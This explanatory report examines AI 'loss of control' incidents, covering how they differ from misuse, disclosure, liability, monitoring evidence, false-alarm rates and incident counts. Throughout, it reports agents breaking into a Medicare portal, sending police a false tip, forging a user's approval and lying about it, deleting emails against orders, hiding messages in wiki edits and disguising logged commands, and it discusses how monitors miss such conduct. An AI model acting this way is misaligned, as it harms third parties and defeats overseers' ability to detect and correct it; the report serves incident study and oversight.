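Companies that sell security products are among the sharpest critics of the agencies' distinction. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises, in Arabic, a BleepingComputer article sponsored by the identity-security vendor BeyondTrust. The BleepingComputer article argues that the exclusion of hijacked agents is hard to apply because investigators often don't know the agent's intent during an incident. They do have an account, its permissions and a log of its actions, so the article argues that they should first ask whose credentials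 the agent used.

BeyondTrust sells tools for managing credentials, so it has an interest in that answer, but the practical difficulty is real. The company counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to about 132,000 prompts. That is nearly ten commands per prompt, so a responder may have to look through many steps to find where an unwanted action began.

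Research by another vendor, Darktrace, suggests that an agent's behaviour may not settle the question either. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that Darktrace's researchers tricked an agent into believing that an attack was an authorised security test. In a separate simulation of a company's network, agents used hacking techniques to reach an objective, reportedly without an attacker present or an explicit instruction to hack. Phil Harris of the research firm IDC told IT Brew that he found nothing "expressly remarkable" in the research. The second finding is familiar by now, but together the two show why a victim shouldn't assume either that a person is behind an agent's attack or that no one is.

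Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves the people an agent harms exposed. Whether the agent was hijacked or acted without instructions, a hospital that has lost its patient records needs to know what the agent took and which passwords to change.

That is a good argument for giving victims the same protection whatever the cause, but a less convincing description of the guidance, in which the agencies do tell organisations to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target. However, those practices are voluntary and the agencies wrote them for control incidents, so the victims of a hijacked agent have to rely on other rules.

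### Different causes need different repairs

The main reply to these critics is that responders can act before they know the cause. Whatever it is, they can stop the agent, cut off its access and replace exposed credentials. They need to know the cause later, when they decide how to prevent a repeat.

After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic banned the group's accounts, told the affected organisations and improved its systems for detecting attacks. Banning accounts would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because no hostile customer was behind it. When an outsider has hijacked an agent with planted text, the operator has to find where the text got in and limit what the agent can do after reading untrusted text. A backdoored model may need to be replaced.

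When nobody directed the action, the fault may lie in the model's training, and other agents running on the same model may share it. The US guidance therefore tells organisations to pause similar agents and check whether they have failed in the same way. According to National Law Review, it also warns that a careless recovery during training could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident. Retraining one model would do little to stop misuse of ARTEX, because its users can connect the program to another model.

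NIST's plans only partly separate loss of control from misuse. According to MeriTalk, the institute may split its main guide to incident response into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. The second part would group people's deliberate misuse with models' mistakes. A separate document covers capable agents that act outside the scope of their task during training and testing.

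### Reporting and disclosure

How an event is classified can determine whether anyone outside the company hears about it. The US guidance asks organisations to meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Sharing information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an event is both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, the company may therefore have a legal duty to report the intrusion but no federal duty to explain why the agent attacked. A hijacked agent's break-in can still fall under the cybersecurity rules, so it may have to be reported even if it isn't classified as a control incident.

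OpenAI handled two events in 2026 differently because of how it had classified them. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced its role the day after discovering it. Starting in mid-May, its agents also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site, which they used to exchange messages. OpenAI classed this as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described, and did not disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company acknowledged the episode in September, after outside researchers had published evidence. OpenAI said there was no clear standard yet for reporting such events.

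In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, the security vendor Keeper Security blames the misalignment label for the delay. Reuters reported another possible reason, that OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face. The label made no difference to the people who ran the wiki, which agents were filling with messages.

OpenAI has since adopted a framework that lets any employee flag a case and ask the company to publish it. ITPro reports that technical staff decide whether to publish it. This should make more cases public, but the company still judges its own conduct.

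### Who is answerable?

Who directed an action and who should answer for it are separate questions, though in misuse cases they often have the same answer. South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica. The fact that the software did most of the work would not be a defence for them.

People other than the attackers may share the responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that ARTEX's developer says the program was only for authorised testing and that he had no part in the attacks. He removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies still circulate. Whether he should have foreseen the abuse is a separate question from the attackers' guilt.

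People can still be responsible for an AI system's action when nobody directed it, just as a dog owner can be liable for a bite she never ordered. The system can't pay compensation or repair a customer's database, and people chose the agent's task, its permissions, the model it ran on and how closely anyone watched it. At PocketOS, for example, somebody had let an agent delete live data without asking first.

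Whether anyone directed the AI can still matter legally. Many crimes require intent, so a prosecutor may have a much weaker case against a company whose agent broke into a network uninstructed than against one whose manager ordered the break-in. A negligence suit would instead depend on whether the company took reasonable care. National Law Review's lawyers expect the US agencies' practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a company that gave its agent unlimited access and kept no logs would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

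The delivery firm's agent might use one company's model, another's scaffolding and a third's cloud servers, and each company could blame the others after an accident. Participants in NIST's workshop called for contracts to specify vendors' responsibilities and when they must report incidents, ExecutiveGov reports. Such a contract can settle which company pays, but it doesn't bind a stranger whose data the agent took. She may have to work out which company to sue before she knows whether anyone told the agent to take the data.

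## How would a loss of control event be recognised?

The victim of an intrusion usually starts with their own system's records, while the agent's operator holds most of the other evidence. An investigator who can get both can work through five questions in order.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| What happened, according to the affected system's own records? | If a service stopped responding, there was an outage, whatever caused it. If a program went wrong without any unusual request from outside, suspect a bug. If something read, changed or sent what it shouldn't have, misuse and loss of control are both possible. |
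| Did an AI agent's account or credentials do it? | An ordinary program's account suggests a bug, and a person's account suggests misuse or a human mistake. If it was an agent's account, compare the model's request with what the software did. A mismatch suggests a bug in the agent's tools. |
| Did a person or planted text direct the action? | If so, suspect misuse, or a mistake by whoever gave the order. If not, loss of control becomes likely. |
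| Which limit did it cross? | If it crossed none, the agent probably just did its task badly. If it crossed a significant limit that the operator had set or relied on, it was a loss of control event. |
| Could people stop it, and when? | This affects how serious the event was, not what kind it was. If something blocked the agent before it crossed the limit, the event was a near-miss. |

An outage can also be a loss of control event, as when an agent shuts down servers without permission, so investigators keep looking after they find one. They leave the questions about instructions and limits until late because people can argue about them for weeks, and it helps to establish first what the agent did.

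### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

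OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had not needed a private account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Services Australia's security team confirmed in September that the portal had a flaw. The flaw had no effect until the agent used it, so it explains how the agent got in but not why it tried.

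Those details come from OpenAI, but the diagnosis should start with the portal's own records. These may not be much help, as Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's systems failed to detect the breach and that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI also said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated figures and no patients' medical histories. This is more reassuring, because a search of the logs could miss evidence of access, but the agent could not have taken records that the portal didn't hold.

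The agent used no account, so it could not have been identified by its credentials. Only OpenAI's records of the run could connect the access to its agent. The same problem can arise inside a company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* notes that shared accounts and borrowed logins make it hard to tell which agent did something, and recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner.

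Nobody seems to have directed the break-in. If OpenAI had told the agent to test the portal's security, the agent would have been following instructions, and without Australia's permission the access would probably have been misuse. An investigator should also check everything the agent read beforehand, in case a web page contained planted instructions. OpenAI didn't mention any when it said that its "models took actions we did not intend", and it would have had good reason to do so if its agent had been hijacked.

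The US agencies' definition of a control incident concerns limits that the operator imposed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent found a way around blocks that were "telling the AI agent 'no'", but those blocks belonged to Services Australia, not the operator. The case therefore depends on the implied limit that an agent researching public spending should not break into a government server, which few operators would dispute. If the portal had published the files on an open page by mistake, and the agent had simply read them, it would have been hard to say that the agent crossed any limit.

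Nobody stopped the agent because nobody knew what it was doing, so this was a loss of control event under the US agencies' definition. It was also a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. It falls far short of definitions that require an operator to have lost the ability to respond, because OpenAI could presumably have ended the run at any time and found no sign that the agent had set up continuing access.

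### How long it took anyone to notice

OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI told Services Australia about a month later, at 2:42 am on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an address for public reports of such flaws.

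The agency's staff did not see the email until a routine check of the inbox the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and it took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay and for writing only to a public mailbox. He had a point, but some of the later delay was the government's own. (The usual figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone it is 83.)

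Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the tip at 11:27 pm on 18 July while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended the automated testing and added a further check for future tests. The police called the delay unacceptable.

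The police could not have identified this as a loss of control event on their own, because their records contained only a vague, anonymous message that would have looked the same if a person had written it as a prank. Only Anthropic's records showed that a model was responsible and what its instructions had prohibited.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some involving US government websites. The company says it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the diagnoses.

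The table compares both cases with three others. The count starts on the day an agent first reached or contacted the affected party, except for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where it starts when the agent's activity began.

| Event | Began in 2026 | Who noticed first | Time until the operator knew | Time until the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days | 84 days |
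| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, though a spam filter had caught the tip | 72 days | 81 days |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Unclear, though the model recognised its mistake and stopped | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than 3 days |
| AISI's agent and an open-source project | 25 July | People the agent had approached, who grew suspicious | 3 days | As the messages arrived |

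According to Parnes, Google took about four months to confirm its incidents. In the AISI case, people noticed a suspicious piece of code, but it was AISI's monitoring that linked the code to an agent in a test.

Live monitoring found events within days, while searches of old records found them after weeks or months. Other cases roughly fit this pattern. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of OpenAI's less serious cases. The company took ten days to discover that a model had used exposed passwords for software, and 22 days to discover that another had written stray instructions into its own summaries.

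These delays give some support to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), which argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. But they probably understate the typical delay, because the table can include only events that somebody eventually found and disclosed. An agent that got into a server in June and left no obvious trace would still be missing from it.

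### What each kind of evidence can prove

An agent's activity log is usually the most important evidence, and it should include refused requests. If one agent stumbles on a private file and another reaches the same file after three refusals, the final entries in their logs may be identical, and only the refusals would distinguish the two cases.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to keep, including rejected actions, network logs, the model's parameters, earlier saved versions of the model and the environment it was working in. With the same model and environment, investigators can rerun the task many times. They may never reproduce the event exactly, but they can estimate how often the model behaves that way.

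Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the weaknesses of logs with a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. Storing every reasoning step and request could cost more than the bank is willing to pay, and different companies hold different parts of the record. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary network and login monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents.

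A complete log can also look normal even when an agent has done harm. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, points out that an agent can do harm while every request returns the standard code for success. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right. If the delivery agent cancels another firm's booking, the carrier's website will show the cancellation as successful.

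An agent might also falsify the record, as some did during the Hugging Face attack by disguising their commands. The US agencies therefore call for time-stamped logs that resist tampering, and for operators to prevent agents from accessing the logs and the monitoring software.

Another source of evidence is a "canary", the agencies' term for an alarm placed where the agent has no reason to go. The delivery firm could put a fake customer record in a folder that the agent doesn't need for any of its tasks, and have the system alert an engineer whenever anything opens it. Such an alarm should rarely go off by mistake. But it works only where someone has placed it, and it can't detect an agent that breaks a rule inside its permitted area. OpenAI could not have put one on the Medicare portal because it didn't own the portal.

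The model's written reasoning can show that it noticed a limit before crossing it, as when the agent wrote that only the target server was authorised. *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends monitoring this text for unsafe plans, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. But a model may not write down everything that affects its next action. Anthropic has also warned that models may understand human oversight better than researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Incriminating reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence that a model knowingly crossed a limit than innocent reasoning is that it didn't.

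An agent's own account of the event, given afterwards, is weaker still. Parnes calls it a claim, not evidence. Some summaries written by OpenAI's models, for example, called for hiding mistakes from the user. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI caught these cases because it monitored the agents' working notes as well as their final answers.

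The agencies advise that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the agent's cross-check them. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack came out before this advice and did not meet it, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved.

Reports from outsiders are useful because neither the agent nor its operator produced them. But outsiders usually see only the effects, and their reports can go unread if they reach the wrong inbox. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to set up channels through which affected third parties can report control incidents. Operators also need channels for warning others, as the Medicare email showed.

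Much of this evidence reaches people through a monitor, which is often another AI model that reads the agent's output. The agencies tell operators to write down each agent's permitted actions in advance, since a monitor can't detect a breach of unspecified limits. They also recommend watching the model, the scaffolding, the machine and the network, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

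An agent's output might contain text that misleads the monitor, so the agencies want operators to test monitors against attack. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or is tampered with. After an incident, operators can replay the agent's record to check that the improved controls would have caught it.

### IST's seven indicators

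The five questions concern one event at a time, while the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators are meant to show whether a wider loss of control is approaching. Tkeshelashvili (2026) defines them in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* and says some have already appeared in experiments or real use. The right-hand column lists places where an investigator might look for each indicator.

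| Indicator | Meaning | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Reasoning that conflicts with what the agent tells its operator |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or situations, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Messages to people and to other agents |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | Differences between the agent's reports and its log |
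| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | What the agent does after someone tries to stop or change it |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or other outside resources beyond its authority | Network records, permissions and canaries |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong objective, which had succeeded in training | Behaviour in training compared with behaviour in new conditions |
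| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned over repeated deployments | The same tests repeated over months |

The Medicare case best fits unauthorised resource acquisition, since the agent obtained files beyond its authority. The fit is loose because Tkeshelashvili's description also covers data theft meant to give a system lasting capabilities, whereas this agent seems to have obtained the files for figures on medical spending. The false Philadelphia tip hardly counts as systematic deception, because it was a single instance.

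An investigator can't establish drift or goal misgeneralisation from a single log. Scheming is also hard to establish, because an agent that concealed its aims well would leave little evidence of them. An investigator who starts by looking for scheming may read too much into an odd sentence in the agent's reasoning. She would do better to establish first what the agent did and which limit it crossed.

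### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because incidents are so rare. In Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests, about one run in 23,500 had reached a real organisation. Assume that a monitor catches 99% of such runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal ones. Over 2,350,000 runs, the numbers would be:

- 100 incidents, of which the monitor catches 99;
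- 2,349,900 normal runs, of which it wrongly flags about 2,350.

That is about 24 false alarms for each true one, so only 4% of the alarms would be real. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d)

where p is the share of runs that are incidents, f is the share of normal runs the monitor wrongly flags, and d is the share of incidents it catches. Raising d from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. Cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would bring it down to 2.4 false alarms for each true one.

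The software company Snowflake found a similar ratio in practice. Its *Beyond the Prompt* describes a review of 610 agent sessions that the company's detector had flagged. Snowflake confirmed 21 as real detections and 561 as authorised work, a ratio of about 1 to 27. The rest were uncertain. Much of the authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks, resembled an attack.

The numbers 27 and 24 are close by coincidence. Snowflake designed its detector mainly to catch people misusing agents, though some of the confirmed cases involved agents that had exceeded their task. The figures also come from Snowflake itself, and a review of flagged sessions can't show how many incidents the detector missed.

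A ratio of 24 false alarms to each real one is manageable if reviewers read every alarm properly. If each alarm takes half an hour, the 2,449 alarms in the example would take about 1,220 hours, or a little over 12 hours for each incident caught, which is reasonable if the incident is a break-in at a hospital. The greater danger is that reviewers who have seen 24 harmless alarms in a row will dismiss the next one. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among people who review security alerts. Even when staff investigate a genuine alert, they may not stop the test, as OpenAI found in June.

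Operators can also pass flagged runs to a second monitor. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were independent, about 98 true alarms and two false ones would remain. But the two monitors would probably make many of the same mistakes, because an authorised security review looks suspicious to both.

The problem gets much worse when incidents are rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that found four incidents. A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would also have flagged about 481,000 harmless transcripts, far too many for people to read.

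An operator can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate by reviewing its alarms, but the share of incidents it catches is harder to establish because nobody has a list of the ones it missed. The usual substitute is to stage incidents and count how many the monitor detects. This works only if models behave in staged incidents as they do in real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is reassuring about those models' conduct, but it also means a monitor's detection rate on staged incidents may not hold for real ones.

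## How many events have been recorded, and what do the counts show?

Nobody has a full list of loss of control events. The most widely quoted total comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set up in February 2026 with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). It searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people show an AI system misbehaving, and has no access to companies' logs.

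### How the Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first results. Software collects posts that mention AI, contain either a word linked to scheming or an expression of shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It found 3,391,950 such posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. These are posts that might contain a transcript, although the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

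A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to give low scores to jokes, advertising, ordinary mistakes and behaviour the user had deliberately provoked, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misbehaviour for which an innocent explanation was less plausible. Excluding experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same event, and merging the duplicates left 698 incidents.

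Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals". They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. For example, they include an agent that openly disobeys its user and one that follows its task but hides how it did so.

This definition is wider than the US agencies' definition of a control incident because it includes deception even when it is hard to name a limit that the AI crossed. For example, the Observatory counts it as deception that Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months that human staff were reviewing his suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, when it had no such reviewers to send them to. The definition is narrower in another way, because the paper excludes experiments. That rule would exclude the best-documented loss of control event of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, because it began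 in a test.

### What the incidents look like

One incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, more than any other. An agent built with OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop. It later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions.

In another case, Claude was working on a website and generated a message that appeared to come from the user, approving the changes and ending "Please deploy". It then put the site online, which deleted files, and when challenged, it claimed the user had sent the message. Sina lists similar cases from the summer, including an agent that imitated its user's writing style in an order to delete a folder of source code.

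The highest-scoring incident, the only one to reach 8, involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The evidence is unusually good because Shambaugh published his own account and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions. Those instructions did not tell the agent to do anything like this.

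Most of the evidence is weaker. No incident scored 9, and 516 of the 698 (74%) scored 5, the minimum. Most incidents did limited, repairable damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also concede that the AI's poor understanding may explain the more harmful cases better than scheming does. For example, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. This could still be a control incident under the US agencies' definition, which doesn't depend on why the agent did it.

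### What the rise could mean

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of its data and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Statistical tests show that the rise in incidents is far too large to be random day-to-day variation, but they can't identify the cause.

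One possible cause of the increase is that people were posting more. The researchers partly controlled for this by comparing incidents with suspicious posts. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 and suspicious posts by a factor of 1.7, so the number of incidents per suspicious post almost tripled, to about 2.9 times its earlier level. If people had only posted more of the same material, that ratio would have stayed flat. It could still have risen if they had learned to post better evidence, such as a readable screenshot of the whole exchange instead of a complaint with a picture attached.

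The researchers did not control for the number of agents in use, which may be the largest gap. If three times as many people were running coding agents in March as in October, incidents could have tripled without any agent becoming less reliable. The paper lists nine sets of launches during the period, including OpenClaw and several coding models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider use as a possible explanation for the increase, along with more capable models, a greater tendency to misbehave, and changes in what people report.

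Some transcripts may be staged or misread. The scoring instructions filter out many of these, but nobody can verify most screenshots. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. That is respectable for a difficult judgement, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a rare error. If Claude wrongly gave one post in 500 a score of 5 or more, about 367 of the 895 reports would be false.

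However, a constant error rate of that size could not explain the trend. It would produce about 62 false reports in the first month and 107 in the last, because the number of false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts. The scorer's mistakes might therefore inflate the total a good deal while hiding part of a real increase. Fakes could account for the rise only if they became more common or more convincing.

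The paper also dates incidents by when people posted about them. In a final check, the researchers split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents, although they describe two of the five as later reports of events already in the group and a third as a round-up. One of the events appears to be the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, which happened three months before the data begin. A few extra cases hardly change a total of 698, but a widely discussed event can enter the count late and more than once.

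### The record in July

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the 158 in June (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). The comparison with June makes the rise look steeper than it was over the year, because July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10 a day in the paper's final month, while June averaged only 5.3. The record was set over a slightly different period, the 30 days to 7 August, which had 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. That was about 7% above the previous peak, which Sina gives as 10.5 a day in March.

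The rapid winter growth therefore did not continue. At that pace, July would have brought roughly 2,000 incidents, but the daily figure fell by about half between March and June and then recovered. The recovery coincided with heavy news coverage of the Hugging Face break-in, which could have made people more likely to notice odd behaviour and post about it. Sina's report gives no figure for the growth in posts generally, so the recovery in incidents can't be compared with it, as was done in the paper for the earlier rise.

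Sina also dates all 1,664 incidents to 2026 in its headline, but the Observatory's data begin in October 2025, so the total may include some from 2025.

The true number of events is almost certainly higher than any of these figures. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases. A nurse or clerk may not recognise when an agent misbehaves, and a bank employee may not be allowed to publish a screenshot. The Observatory's records are good evidence that agents disobey and deceive people in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or whether it is becoming more likely per run.

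### What companies and databases record

AI companies have the logs that the Observatory lacks, but they find old events only when they search for them. For example, Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs.

Even this count was too low, because the AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

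The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That threshold excludes milder events, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The search also relied on an AI reviewer, which can be a weakness. In a separate exercise, Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

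Anthropic also reassessed the first three incidents, which in July it had considered closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After rerunning parts of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. This reassessment alone would move three entries in a table of incidents sorted by cause.

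The incidents began before July, when the companies started disclosing them. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission by May. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, uses the later date when he lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as part of a trend that "started in July". All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by one outside firm, as The Next Web points out, so the cases are less independent than they appear when listed by company.

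Two public databases cover much more than loss of control. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, holds about 16,358 incidents and hazards. One entry concerns job cuts at Barclays, which the monitor's AI-written explanation describes as harm caused by AI. The monitor also recorded the news of the Observatory's July figure, which was more than 300 incidents, as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

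The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers use to catalogue harms from AI, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. The two sources count different things. The AI Incident Database includes misuse by people, such as a case in which a Californian police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, many of which were too technical or did too little harm to make the news.

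### Three fractions that are not failure rates

It is tempting to divide each count by the number of things searched. The results differ enormously.

| What was counted | What it is divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 698 incidents that people posted on X | 183,420 posts that passed the first filter | 0.38%, or 1 in 263 |
| 6 of Anthropic's test runs | 141,006 runs that could have had internet access | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |
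| 10 of AISI's test runs | 122 runs with deliberate internet access | 8.2%, or 1 in 12 |

These figures don't seem to be comparable failure rates. If they were, agents in AISI's tests would have been about 1,900 times as likely to misbehave as those in Anthropic's, even though Claude Mythos 5 appears in both.

The first fraction depends on how the researchers filtered the posts. People don't post screenshots of sessions in which an agent did as it was told, so the 183,420 posts were already selected for apparent trouble. If the researchers had divided by all 3,391,950 posts they collected, they would have gotten about 1 in 4,900, and the same incidents would have looked more than 18 times rarer.

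Anthropic's fraction is just as sensitive to the size of the search. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known incidents rose from three to four. BTW Media describes the 141,006 runs as "the scope of a review" and notes that they differed in model, test, date and opportunity. If only 600 of those runs had put Claude in a position where it could reach a real company but not its intended target, the six bad runs would be 1% of them.

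AISI's fraction has a clearer denominator, but its 8.2% average combines very different rates for the seven models: 21% for Mythos 5, about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five. The runs also influenced one another, and Anthropic notes that AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately.

### What a usable rate would need

Anthropic's follow-up experiments come closer to a proper comparison. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and ran several models on it. It reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because every model faced the same task and the same test of harm, the difference is evidence that the models themselves differ. The results don't give the rate in ordinary use, because few people ask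 an agent to attack anything and because the models said, correctly, that they believed they were in a simulation.

Repeated runs can also show whether an outcome was typical, which counting a single incident cannot. Anthropic's research model stopped attacking a target once it realised the target was real. When the company restarted that run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

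To calculate a rate of events for agents in ordinary use, researchers need a fixed definition of an event, including a written rule for what counts as "significant", and the number of runs in which the agent had an opportunity to cross a limit. OpenAI's figures for summaries that called for hiding mistakes are useful partly because the company checked each summary in a defined set for the same thing.

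The search must also miss few events, or miss a known share of them. If reviewers confirm c incidents among n runs, and staged tests suggest that the monitor catches a share d of real ones, then

estimated rate = c ÷ (d × n)

If a monitor catches 80% of incidents and 40 are confirmed in a million runs, the estimated rate is 50 per million. Without this correction for missed incidents, a company with a poor monitor could appear to have the safest agents.

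A report of no incidents also needs to give the number of runs. If n independent runs contain no incidents, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the incident rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If the delivery firm's agent has done 300 jobs without crossing a limit, the dispatcher can say with that confidence that it crosses one in fewer than about 1% of jobs. To claim a rate below 1 in 23,500, she would need about 70,000 jobs without an incident. Runs that share a faulty setup or read one another's messages are not independent, so they provide less evidence.

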